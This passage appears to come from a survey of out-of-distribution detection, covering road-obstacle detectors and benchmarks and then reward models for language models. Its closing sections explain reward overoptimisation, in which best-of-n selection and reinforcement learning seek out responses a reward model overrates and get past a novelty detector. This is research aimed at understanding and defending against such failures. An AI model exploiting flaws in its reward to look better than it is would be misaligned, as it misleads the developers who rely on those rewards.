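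Nalisnick and colleagues reach a similar explanation for the real datasets: the house numbers have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance. Turning images greyer raised their density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) puts the point more generally. If the foreign data follow a distribution q, their average log density under the model p is

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

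The KL term grows as q differs more from p, which lowers the density, as it should. H(q) is the entropy of the foreign data, and it is low for simple images. If the images are simple enough, their low entropy raises the density more than the KL term lowers it. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) finds the same pattern within a single dataset, where many independently trained models give the highest densities to CIFAR-10 images with smooth backgrounds and little fine detail.

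Researchers disagree about how surprising this is. *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental cause unresolved, while *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues that nobody should have expected novel data to have lower densities. A better density model would not necessarily help. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, detection improved steadily as they made the model of the familiar data worse.

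Road detectors usually fit the density model to a segmentation network's internal features, which avoids some of the trouble with raw pixels. Embedding density, one such method, uses a normalizing flow. It has an AUPRC of 62% on LostAndFound, whose roads resemble those in Cityscapes, but 0.8% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track. Chan and colleagues attribute the poor result to domain shift. A density model assigns a low density to both an unfamiliar road surface and the object lying on it.

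A ratio of two densities avoids part of this problem, because a strange road surface may be about equally unlikely under both. The detector UEM compares how well a pixel fits a distribution learned from stand-in novel objects with how well it fits the distribution of familiar pixels. Its generative version has an AUPRC of 88.3% on the obstacle track. A version that gets the ratio from a discriminative model, trained to tell the two kinds of pixel apart, reaches 94.4%.

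### Redrawing the image

Re-synthesis methods use the segmentation network's mistakes to detect unfamiliar objects. The segmentation network first labels every pixel, and a generative network then draws a new street scene from the labels alone. If the label map has "road" where the crate is, the new image shows bare asphalt there. A third network compares the two images and gives a high score where they differ meaningfully.

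The hard part is comparing the redrawn image with the original. A label map contains no colours, so a red car may be redrawn in blue, and even a large difference in brightness can be irrelevant. Simple subtraction would flag both. SynBoost also gives its comparison network the softmax entropy and a measure of perceptual difference that is less sensitive to changes such as the colour of a car. JSRNet and its successor DaCUP redraw only the road, which is a narrower task than redrawing a whole street.

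Shoeb and colleagues consider slow inference the main disadvantage of this family, but Chan and colleagues' timings give that limited support. The original re-synthesis method took 1.4 seconds per image and SynBoost took 2.1, compared with 1.2 for maximum softmax, although the re-synthesis method used a lighter segmentation network. All three are far too slow for a moving car.

### Rejected by all

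The pixel classifiers described so far have to divide 100% of the probability among their classes at every pixel. Mask2Former, a newer segmentation network, doesn't. It predicts a set of regions, each with a mask m that has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel and a set of class probabilities p for the region as a whole. The score of class k at a pixel adds up the contributions of all the regions:

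qₖ = Σᵢ pᵢ(k) × mᵢ

If no mask covers the crate, all of these class scores are close to zero. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, turned this into a novelty score, whose name is short for "rejected by all":

RbA = −Σₖ tanh(qₖ)

The tanh function keeps each term between 0 and 1, and the highest possible RbA is 0. With three classes, a pixel of clean asphalt might have class scores of 0.95, 0 and 0, which gives an RbA of −0.74. A crate pixel with class scores of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 gets −0.10.

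A pixel on the border between road and car might have class scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Its largest score is well below the asphalt's, so a detector that uses only the largest score would rank every outline in the image as suspicious. RbA sums over all the classes and gives the border pixel −0.92, which ranks it as safe as the asphalt. Nayal and colleagues credit this sum for much of the reduction in false alarms.

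The method relies on each region prediction acting as a separate yes-or-no test for one class. To check whether it does, Nayal and colleagues switched off every region prediction except the one specialising in a given class. Accuracy hardly changed for most classes but dropped for rare ones such as train, truck and bus.

RbA can miss the crate if the mask for "road" extends over it, because the class score for road is then high and RbA treats the crate as familiar. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection* (2024) argues that methods like RbA often fail to outline a whole unknown object because they find it only as pixels left over after every known mask. RbA's score also depends on the Mask2Former design and doesn't transfer easily to other networks. Shoeb and colleagues describe versions with about 200 million parameters as impractical for real-time use in a car.

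### Results on the obstacle track

Shoeb and colleagues collected results for the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, with novel objects as the positive class. Some of the detectors used outlier exposure, which means training on stand-in novel objects.

| Method | Outlier exposure | AUPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density | No | 0.82% | 46.38% |
| Ensemble | No | 1.06% | 77.20% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | No | 4.88% | 50.31% |
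| Maximum softmax | No | 15.72% | 16.60% |
| Image re-synthesis | No | 37.71% | 4.70% |
| DaCUP | No | 81.50% | 1.13% |
| Maximized entropy | Yes | 85.07% | 0.75% |
| RbA | No | 87.85% | 3.33% |
| PixOOD | No | 88.90% | 0.30% |
| RbA | Yes | 95.12% | 0.08% |

Obstacles make up about 0.3% of the evaluated pixels, so a random detector would have an AUPRC of about 0.3%. An average image has roughly 810,000 road pixels and 2,500 obstacle pixels. At the threshold that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels, maximum softmax wrongly flags about 134,000 road pixels per image, and RbA with outlier exposure flags about 650.

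Shoeb and colleagues attribute the low rank of uncertainty scores to poor calibration, which makes predictions on unseen classes overconfident. Calibration alone can't be the reason, because AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores. That order is wrong because some obstacle pixels get confident labels, while borders between classes and odd patches of road get uncertain ones. There are more than 300 road pixels for every obstacle pixel, so ranking even a small share of the road too high sharply lowers precision.

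Part of the gap also comes from the networks. Developers submitted the entries over several years and built them on different segmentation models. Chan and colleagues' dropout network scored 80.3% on ordinary Cityscapes segmentation, and the one behind maximum softmax scored 90.3%. (The measure is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class it divides the pixels that belong to both the predicted and the true region by the pixels that belong to either, then averages over the classes.)

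The ensemble row doesn't show that ensembles in general perform poorly, either. It records one early submission, which used a segmentation network that Chan and colleagues don't list. The submission's output was also unusually noisy. On the benchmark's other track, it produced about 1.5 million separate false regions in 100 images before the standard filter removed the small ones, compared with 713 for maximum softmax.

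Shoeb and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by computing several scores on the same network, which was built on DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabelled images. Softmax entropy had an AUPRC of 42.7% and an FPR95 of 4.3%, far better than the 15.7% and 16.6% for maximum softmax in the table. A better network can therefore greatly improve the results of an uncertainty score.

Maximum logit and entropy had the same AUPRC to two decimal places on the obstacle track, and almost the same FPR95. Maximum logit was ahead on LostAndFound, with 60% against 37%, and was better at finding whole objects on both datasets. The size of the logits can matter as much as the three-pixel example suggests, but on the obstacle track it made almost no difference to how well individual pixels were ranked.

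In Nayal and colleagues' tests, too, changing the network mattered much more than changing the scoring formula. On Road Anomaly, an older set of 60 images, plain maximum logit on Mask2Former had an AUPRC of 77.3%, and RbA without outlier exposure had 78.5%. RbA also reduced FPR95 from 16.9% to 11.8%. When they replaced the part of the network that extracts image features with an older design, RbA's AUPRC fell to 38.1%.

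Recent detectors often build on large general-purpose models. PixOOD uses DINOv2 features to model how each familiar class varies, without any stand-in objects. In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) do no training. To outline the road, they prompt SAM 2, a general segmentation model, with three points low in the image to mark road, two points higher up to mark what isn't road, and a box around the lower 70% of the image. Each pixel's novelty score is one minus its probability of being road. A depth model then helps remove false alarms such as manhole covers and lane markings, which lie flat on the surface.

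This method has an AUPRC of 51.3% and an FPR95 of 3.8% on the obstacle track. It beats the older uncertainty scores by a wide margin but remains far below RbA and PixOOD. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that links images with text. The paper reports results on the benchmark's small public validation sets, so its figures shouldn't be ranked with the others.

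### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed including unfamiliar examples in a detector's training data. The hope is that a model trained to make low-confidence predictions on unrelated images, which are plentiful, will also do so on other unfamiliar inputs. They reported significant improvements on images and text.

For road images, developers usually take the stand-ins from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They choose objects that fit none of the Cityscapes classes, cut them out and paste them into Cityscapes street scenes. Then they continue training the segmentation network on the altered images. Maximized entropy, one of the standard methods, uses this loss:

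loss = (1 − λ) × L_familiar + λ × L_outlier

L_familiar is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels on familiar pixels, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. On outlier pixels, L_outlier = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ, which is lowest when all K classes have the same probability. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, the loss for a pasted suitcase is about 7.1 if the network classifies it as road with 99% confidence and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other classes, compared with 2.9 if all 19 classes are equally likely. The network therefore learns to give pasted objects high entropy, and entropy serves as the novelty score.

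Other methods change the penalty to suit their score. Liu and colleagues penalise familiar inputs whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. Nayal and colleagues lower all the class scores on pasted pixels. They use only 300 COCO images and retrain 0.21% of the network's parameters.

The DINOv2 comparison shows the benefit of outlier exposure most clearly because the network and the score stay the same. Outlier exposure raised the AUPRC of softmax entropy from 42.7% to 81.5% and cut FPR95 from 4.3% to 1.0%. But it doesn't make every method work well, since PEBAL, which also trained on pasted objects, has an AUPRC of only 5% on the obstacle track.

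#### The cost to ordinary segmentation

In the same comparison, outlier exposure lowered mIoU, a measure of ordinary segmentation accuracy, by about two points from 83%. Shoeb and colleagues call such a loss highly undesirable because a car encounters familiar objects far more often than unknown ones. Nayal and colleagues report almost no loss for RbA, from 82.25% to 82.20%, but Shoeb and colleagues measured a drop of 2.5 points when they tested it. It is unclear from the two papers which figure a developer should expect.

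UEM avoids the loss by leaving the segmentation network unchanged and training a separate module to find outliers. Zhao and colleagues see a different risk in designs with two outputs. The novelty map may mark an object where the segmentation map shows none, and the planning software then has to choose between them.

#### Learning the stand-ins

A detector trained on stand-ins for unfamiliar objects may learn to recognise the stand-ins themselves. It could learn to rely on the sharp edges and mismatched lighting of pasted objects, or on the kinds of object in COCO, and miss a roll of carpet that has none of these features. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether an object still counts as out-of-distribution once a model has trained on things like it. They also note that different methods use different outlier datasets and that little research examines how this choice affects the results.

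The obstacle track partly answers this objection. Researchers put real objects on real roads, so a detector that had learned only to spot traces of pasting would gain nothing there. The track is weaker evidence that detectors generalise to new kinds of object, because some of its 31 obstacle types may not be new to them. For example, the track includes stuffed toys, and COCO has a category for teddy bears.

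Results from another field suggest that the choice of stand-ins can matter a great deal. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that even a few outlier images can be useful on some tasks, but that random photographs did little to help a detector find subtle manufacturing defects. Lost cargo resembles the everyday objects in COCO more than a scratch on a metal part does, which may be why the technique works so well on this benchmark. There is less reason to expect the same gain on hazards that aren't objects in the COCO sense, such as an oil spill or a hole in the road.

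## What the road benchmarks measure and what they miss

Most of the results for the best detectors come from the obstacle track's 327 photographs. Some of these detectors do far worse on another set of road photographs, even though that set looks more like their training images.

### From LostAndFound to AnoVox

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) released *Lost and Found*, the first public dataset devoted to small road hazards and lost cargo. It has 112 stereo video sequences from 13 street scenarios. The labels mark only the obstacles and, coarsely, the free road, so researchers can't use them to count false alarms on shop fronts or parked cars.

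Fishyscapes (2019) relabelled 375 of these images so that most of each scene counted towards the score. It kept its test labels private and ran a public leaderboard, which made it harder for developers to tune a detector to those labels. For variety, a second part of the benchmark pasted foreign objects into Cityscapes scenes. Chan and colleagues considered the pasted images unrealistic and counted only seven kinds of object in the real ones. Their own benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, also keeps its labels private but uses only real photographs, with 26 kinds of anomaly on one track and 31 kinds of obstacle on the other.

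SegmentMeIfYouCan treats connected pixels as one region, so overlapping sheep in a flock count as a single anomaly. *OoDIS* gave each object its own label, which raised the count in the 100 anomaly photographs from 262 to 739. Planning software can use the separate labels because each animal may move differently.

These benchmarks mostly define "normal" by the list of Cityscapes classes, but training images can contain objects that aren't on the list, such as dogs. In *AnoVox*, Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) defined "normal" by the training data instead. They generated training and test scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, so they could keep all 178 kinds of test object out of training. *AnoVox* also provides data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Some of the benchmark's anomalies are events, in which the car ahead brakes harder than any car did in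 the training scenes.

Bogdoll and colleagues trained RbA on simulated scenes, without outlier exposure, and it had an AUROC of 57% and an FPR95 of 100%. They suggest detection was harder partly because the same simulator rendered both the anomalies and the training scenes, so the anomalies did not stand out in style. The scoring may also be partly responsible. It converts the results to a grid of half-metre cells, but RbA scored higher when evaluated directly on the camera images. The grid also combines observations from all the sensors. Lidar picked up object anomalies in about 75% of frames and the camera in only about 15%, so some anomalous cells may have been invisible to RbA.

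### The same detectors on two test sets

Shoeb and colleagues collected results for the obstacle track, which has 388 objects of 31 kinds in 327 images, and for the filtered version of LostAndFound, which has 1,709 objects in seven broad groups across 1,043 images. The original LostAndFound paper uses finer categories and counts 37 types of obstacle in the whole dataset. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) reports that 26 of these types appear in both the training and test parts.

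In this table the novel objects are the positive class. RbA, UEM, LR and maximized entropy used outlier exposure.

| Method | Obstacle track: AUPRC | Obstacle track: FPR95 | LostAndFound: AUPRC | LostAndFound: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.12% | 0.08% | 79.25% | 22.57% |
| UEM | 94.38% | 0.10% | 81.04% | 1.45% |
| LR | 92.00% | 0.20% | 83.70% | 100.00% |
| PixOOD | 88.90% | 0.30% | 85.07% | 4.46% |
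| Maximized entropy | 85.07% | 0.75% | 77.90% | 9.70% |
| Maximum softmax | 15.72% | 16.60% | 30.14% | 33.20% |
| Embedding density | 0.82% | 46.38% | 61.70% | 10.36% |

Of the 16 methods with results on both LostAndFound and the obstacle track, 12 have a higher FPR95 on LostAndFound. An average LostAndFound image has about 320,000 labelled road pixels, of which RbA would wrongly flag more than 70,000 and UEM about 4,700. On the obstacle track, RbA would wrongly flag about 650 pixels per image. One would expect fewer false alarms on LostAndFound, since it matches Cityscapes in lighting, camera and location.

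#### Why LR scores 100%

LR's result is partly an artefact of the measure. LR, which Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, first divides the image into segments with SAM, a general segmentation model prompted with a regular grid of points. It then compares each segment with stored examples of road and of obstacles. A small object that lies between the grid points may get no segment, and LR treats its pixels as road by default.

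On LostAndFound, more than 5% of the obstacles disappear in this way. To catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the threshold has to fall to the default score, which flags the whole road. FPR95 could have been close to zero if SAM had outlined 96% of the obstacle pixels, but at 94% it has to be 100%. The LR paper leaves this FPR95 entry blank, even though the method does miss these obstacles and no useful threshold would recover them.

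#### Easier roads, harder obstacles

RbA doesn't depend on SAM, so its drop needs another explanation. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, argue that when a detector scores whole masks, one mistaken mask can produce many false alarms, and that this hurts such detectors most on small objects. Their method, UEM, scores each pixel separately.

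Object-level results suggest that LostAndFound has easier roads but harder obstacles than the obstacle track. RbA, LR and PixOOD covered its obstacles less completely, with average overlap 8 to 13 percentage points lower. But they raised fewer false alarms, as the share of each predicted region that lay on an obstacle was 10 to 21 points higher. FPR95 is very sensitive to poor coverage, because the threshold has to drop far enough to include low-scoring obstacle pixels, and it may then include a lot of road too. Embedding density shows the opposite pattern, because unfamiliar road surfaces were its main weakness.

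The segmentation network also matters. When Shoeb and colleagues applied maximized entropy to their DINOv2 network, FPR95 was 0.99% on the obstacle track and 1.15% on LostAndFound. The original entry's FPR95 was 0.75% on the obstacle track and 9.70% on LostAndFound. So LostAndFound isn't necessarily much harder than the obstacle track for a pixel-level detector that has good features and outlier exposure.

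Nayal, Shoeb and Güney list an FPR95 of 0.50% for RbA on the obstacle track, not 0.08%, so the method has several versions, which may explain part of its jump. They also note that RbA was trained on a second street dataset, Mapillary, so similarity to Cityscapes is a poor guide to how closely a scene resembles its training data. AUPRC isn't directly comparable between the sets because obstacles make up about 0.8% of the scored pixels in LostAndFound and 0.3% on the obstacle track. A higher share raises precision even if the detector separates obstacle pixels from the rest equally well.

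### Choices that flatter the results

Both test sets score only the road, which can lower a detector's measured error rate. Comparing LostAndFound with Fishyscapes shows by how much, because Fishyscapes uses images from the same recordings but scores about 81% of each image instead of 15%. In Chan and colleagues' tests, FPR95 for maximized entropy was 9.7% on the LostAndFound set and 37.7% on 100 Fishyscapes images, and for SynBoost it was 4.6% and 30.9%. Eight of the ten methods did worse on Fishyscapes, and two did better. If a car has already found the road reliably, its detector may not need to check the rest of the image. Otherwise, the higher error rates are closer to what the detector would produce in use.

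Counting pixels favours large and nearby objects. In the LostAndFound camera, which has a focal length of 2,300 pixels, a box 30 cm wide and 30 cm high covers about 1,190 pixels at 20 metres and about 48 at 100 metres. A detector that finds the box only at 20 metres still finds 96% of its pixels across the two views, which meets the 95% that FPR95 requires. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 100 metres in 3.6 seconds and 20 metres in 0.7 seconds, so it has time to brake only if the detector finds the box in the distant view, which hardly affects the score.

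The obstacle track's standard procedure for scoring whole objects also deletes predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. Chan and colleagues chose this limit from the smallest labelled obstacles, so it doesn't exclude whole classes of labelled object. It can still erase a correct detection, for example if a detector finds 40 pixels of a 60-pixel obstacle. Shoeb and colleagues add that the filter hides small, scattered false alarms. The filter doesn't affect AUPRC or FPR95, and developers can submit their own object masks instead of using the standard procedure.

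Synthetic test objects may resemble the stand-ins that a detector trained on. Shoeb and colleagues left out the pasted part of Fishyscapes for this reason, since outlier exposure also pastes objects into street scenes. A detector can have a similar advantage on real photographs. LR's stored obstacle examples came from a company's recordings of real obstacles, made with a test vehicle in cities and on motorways. These examples are probably much closer to the test images than a suitcase cut out of a COCO photograph, but the survey's table marks both as outlier exposure.

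Recording a real hazard in moving traffic is dangerous, so researchers mostly stage simple scenes by placing objects on quiet roads. Shoeb and colleagues note that the datasets therefore lack objects that move or are partly hidden. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that a detector can do well by treating anything on the road as an anomaly. In busy traffic, that rule would flag every car ahead.

The usual score tables also omit speed, so RbA can rank near the top even though Shoeb and colleagues consider its network impractical for real-time use. ATTA, which adapts the network to unfamiliar conditions, nearly doubles the running time of the detector it is added to.

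### Counting objects instead of pixels

Chan and colleagues partly corrected the bias towards large objects by also scoring connected regions. For a true obstacle k, let k̂ be all the predicted regions that touch it, and let A be the pixels of other obstacles. The overlap is

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ k̂| / |(k ∪ k̂) \ A|

Suppose an obstacle covers 100 pixels, and the detector flags 80 of them along with 20 pixels of road. The overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. Removing A means a detector loses almost nothing for covering two neighbouring boxes with one region. The predicted region's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its pixels that lie on an obstacle, is 0.8 in this example.

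For a required overlap τ, an obstacle counts as found if its sIoU exceeds τ, and a predicted region counts as a false alarm if its PPV is τ or less. The F1 score combines the obstacles found (TP), the obstacles missed (FN) and the false alarms (FP):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

The benchmark averages F1 over values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75. A small toy then counts as much as a large sleigh.

The object counts look much worse than the pixel scores. Maximized entropy had an AUPRC of 85% and an FPR95 of 0.8% on the obstacle track, but even with τ at 0.25, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and raised 151 false alarms. Object and pixel scores also rank the methods differently. RbA has the highest AUPRC in the survey but an average F1 of only 57.4%, while LR has the highest F1, at 78.4%.

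Counting objects requires a threshold, and the standard procedure picks it using the test labels. The result can depend heavily on the threshold and on any filtering. For UEM on the obstacle track, the survey lists an average F1 of 43.3% and the LR paper lists 67.2%, although the two papers give practically the same AUPRC and FPR95. A different threshold or filter is one possible explanation.

*OoDIS* is stricter because it requires a separate mask for each object. Its main measure is average precision for whole objects, averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. UGainS, the best of the three methods in the 2024 paper, scored 25.2% overall and 8.5% on objects smaller than 1,000 pixels, where Mask2Anomaly scored 1.3%. Shoeb and colleagues' description of the current benchmarks as saturated therefore fits the pixel scores on the obstacle track much better than it fits the detection of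 separate small objects.

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports new best results on both the obstacle track and *OoDIS*. The method fits density models to DINOv3 features and uses SAM 3, a newer version of SAM, to turn their scores into whole segments. It also uses SAM 3 to find road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives those areas the lowest novelty score in the image. This suppresses false alarms from things like drawings on the asphalt. But if SAM 3 included a crate in the road area, the crate would also get the lowest score.

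### Weather, damaged cameras and lidar

Some newer tests alter the whole image instead of adding an object. In April 2026, researchers presented a comparison of nine detectors on simulated and real driving images at AST, a software-testing conference. They made novel inputs with three weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack. Besides AUROC and AUPRC, they measured running time and F1 at five thresholds, which fills two gaps in the obstacle benchmarks. Detectors based on distances between internal features did best overall, closely followed by density models. The performance of methods that reconstruct the image varied more across conditions.

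This ranking is consistent with embedding density's poor result on the obstacle track because the tasks are different. A score that rises across an entire snowy image is correct in a test that counts snow as novel, but not in one that counts only the crate. A test that counts snow as novel also can't show whether the driving software would have made a mistake in the snow.

A detector's performance also depends on the condition of the camera. *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024), a study from Johannes Kepler University Linz, tested detectors under worn image sensors, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in every one. Even single-pixel changes, like those that occur as a sensor ages, could noticeably alter performance. A threshold chosen with a new camera may therefore give different results a few years later.

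Lidar can help when poor light limits a camera, but public benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar objects in lidar data are recent. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) published *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, a set of real road anomalies recorded in clear daytime conditions, with detailed 3D labels. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) instead took real lidar scans and inserted computer models of objects, including wardrobes and range hoods resized to serve as debris. Insertion makes large test sets easier to build, but Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) argue in *DriveOSS* that it can't fully reproduce how real materials reflect laser light.

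DriveOSS has 12,661 frames from a 128-beam lidar and six cameras, recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions. Its anomalies include ladders, shopping carts and fallen signs. Some were in the road by chance, and the researchers placed others there. An object outside the 19 known classes counts as an anomaly only if it is on the drivable surface or right next to it, so a bench further away is excluded from scoring. The training routes don't overlap with the routes that contain anomalies, so a detector can't do well by memorising a location.

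The benchmark sets its threshold on 17 separate sequences and keeps it fixed for the 16 test sequences. It scores known classes and unknown objects together, so a false alarm on a car lowers the score for cars. Yan and colleagues report large gaps between a model's accuracy on known classes, its ability to rank anomalies, and this combined score.

Clear scenes still supply 77% of the lidar points on anomalies, though they make up 47% of the test frames. Night scenes supply under 4% of those points. A detector could miss every anomaly at night and still catch 96% of the points overall, so results for each condition matter more than the average.

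All these tests score detectors on frames recorded or generated in advance. In a closed-loop test, the car would brake or swerve after a flag, and the next image would depend on its response. AnoVox runs in a simulator, but its car drives on into the object. Its scores can't show whether a flag came early enough for the car to stop, or whether a needless stop would have caused a rear-end collision. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how detecting unfamiliar objects affects planning.

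### What a benchmark for prompts would need

A benchmark for novel prompts could adopt several of these improvements. Like AnoVox, it would need to define what is familiar, based on training data that the researchers can inspect. It should also include many familiar prompts, some oddly worded, to reveal false alarms. In AnoVox's scenarios with strange objects, about 85% of the camera frames show no anomaly, so the scenarios are closer to ordinary driving than photographs chosen for their anomalies.

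A benchmark for detecting novel prompts should count each prompt once. If it counted tokens, one contract of 2,000 tokens would weigh as much as 100 questions of 20 tokens, much as a nearby box counts more than a distant one when a road benchmark counts pixels. It should also report results separately for each language, dialect, format and topic, so that good results on a large group don't hide failures on a small one. RbA's two results differ, which is a reason to use at least two test sets, for example one with new tasks in standard English and one with familiar tasks in a rare dialect.

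Researchers should record whether the model's answer was right, so that they can count false alarms. They should set the threshold on separate prompts, as DriveOSS does with separate drives. If software produces the novel prompts, for instance by adding typos, developers shouldn't train detectors on that software's output.

SegmentMeIfYouCan publishes its images and hides only the labels. A prompt benchmark would have to hide the prompts too, because developers often collect training text from the web, and a published prompt could end up in the next model's training data. The benchmark's organizers would then have to run the detectors themselves or keep replacing the prompts.

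Existing language tests cover parts of this. The TinyStories experiment has a clean reference but uses a toy model. The comparison of film reviews with Yelp reviews measures both novelty and accuracy, but for a classifier with one fixed task. The dialect studies pair each altered text with a standard English version, but they measure how well models handle the altered text, not how well a detector flags it. *OODBench* tests models on images combined with text. None of these is a shared test for detectors of novel text prompts.

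## Flagging inputs on which a reward model is unreliable

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues applied the energy score, a method from image classification, to a reward model. The reward model was a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, that the OpenAssistant project had trained to score responses. In their tests, each prompt was a text to summarise, and the responses were two summaries, of which people had marked the better one. To create novel inputs, they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

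This version of the score replaces the class logits with a pair's two rewards, R_A and R_B, so the energy is −log(exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)). The energy should be higher for less familiar pairs.

| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% |
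| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% |

Translating the prompt lowered the model's accuracy by two points, and translating the summaries lowered it by almost seven. The energy score was also better at detecting translated summaries than translated prompts. But an AUROC of 73% means that it ranked an English pair as more novel than a translated one about a quarter of the time. Ordinary language-identification software would do far better.

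The model's confidence gave little warning either. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus the ECE, or about 87% for the English pairs and 86% for the translated summaries. Confidence therefore barely changed while accuracy fell. With translated prompts, confidence fell to about 81%, a larger drop than in accuracy, so calibration improved.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random to control how far a text was from the training data. When they changed a small share of the words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on unaltered text. This improvement is not very impressive, because neither of two strings of random words is a better summary, so a model that gives each a 50% chance will look calibrated.

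Slightly novel responses are therefore the most dangerous, because they still read like summaries and the reward model is still confident, but its accuracy has already dropped. The translated summaries fall into this group, since the results on them resembled those on text with about 15% of its words changed. The energy score was also weakest on slightly altered text, so neither it nor the model's confidence is a good warning for these responses. A policy changes gradually during training, so its responses probably become slightly novel before they become obviously strange.

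### What a reward doesn't measure

In an image classifier, a high top logit is a loose sign that the image resembles the training data. A high reward is not a sign of this for a response, because training raises the reward of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, and both are training data. A low reward is a sign that the response is bad, but the response may still resemble the training data.

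The zero point is also arbitrary, since training uses only the difference between two rewards. Suppose one pair of responses gets rewards of 2 and 1, and a pair for another prompt gets −3 and −4. In both cases the model gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, but the energy is −2.3 for the first pair and 2.7 for the second. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that even unlimited preference data wouldn't determine the zero point for each prompt, so rewards for different prompts aren't directly comparable.

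The energy score has a worse problem when developers use rewards to improve a policy, because energy falls as rewards rise. If the reward model gives a nonsensical response a reward of 8 and the other response a 1, the pair's energy is about −8, and it looks more familiar than either pair above. The detector therefore misses wrongly high rewards, which are the errors that matter most in training.

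A detector can use the reward model's internal features instead of its output. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, added a small classification layer to Starling-RM-7B, a reward model that picks the better reply in 98% of chat pairs but only 58% of reasoning pairs. They used a Llama 3 model to write artificial examples of novel text and trained the layer to separate these from chat. The layer then distinguished real chat from real code and maths problems with 94.8% accuracy, close to the 95.2% from training on real examples of the novel category. The rest of the reward model stayed frozen, so its rewards didn't change.

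This is outlier exposure for text, and it works well when a developer already knows where the reward model is weak. But code looks very different from chat, so the test doesn't show whether such a layer would flag a bad chat reply that the reward model overrates.

### Novelty produced by optimisation

Developers select and train for high rewards, which favours responses that the reward model overrates. The responses that reach the model therefore depend on its mistakes, whereas a crate falls off a lorry regardless of whether a detector is likely to miss it.

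Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses are of a strange kind that the reward model overrates so much that the system returns one whenever any appear. Suppose a novelty detector removes 95% of these before selection.

| Responses per prompt (n) | Bad winner, no detector | Bad winner, with detector |
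|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 16 | 15% | 0.8% |
| 128 | 72% | 6% |
| 512 | 99% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% |

The detector's recall is 95% in every row, so on a road it would miss one crate in 20 however long the car drove. Here, selection searches the candidates for ones the detector missed, and with enough candidates it nearly always finds one.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the same kind of decline with a real reward model and a small Llama policy. On GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% as n increased, then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward of the chosen response can only rise as n grows, so a developer who watched only the rewards would see steady improvement.

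Reinforcement learning has the same effect but usually moves the policy much further. Training usually penalises drift from the starting policy in proportion to the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where training finds the best possible policy under this penalty. That policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(R/λ), where R is the response's reward and λ is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. The weaker the penalty, the more it amplifies errors in the reward. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the error multiplies that response's odds against a correctly rated one by 2.7 when λ is 1 and by 148 when λ is 0.2.

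### Ensembles of reward models

With an ensemble, a response counts as uncertain when several reward models disagree about it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five reward models from the same pretrained model with different random seeds. They combined the five rewards by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement to measure the "true" quality of every response. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people.

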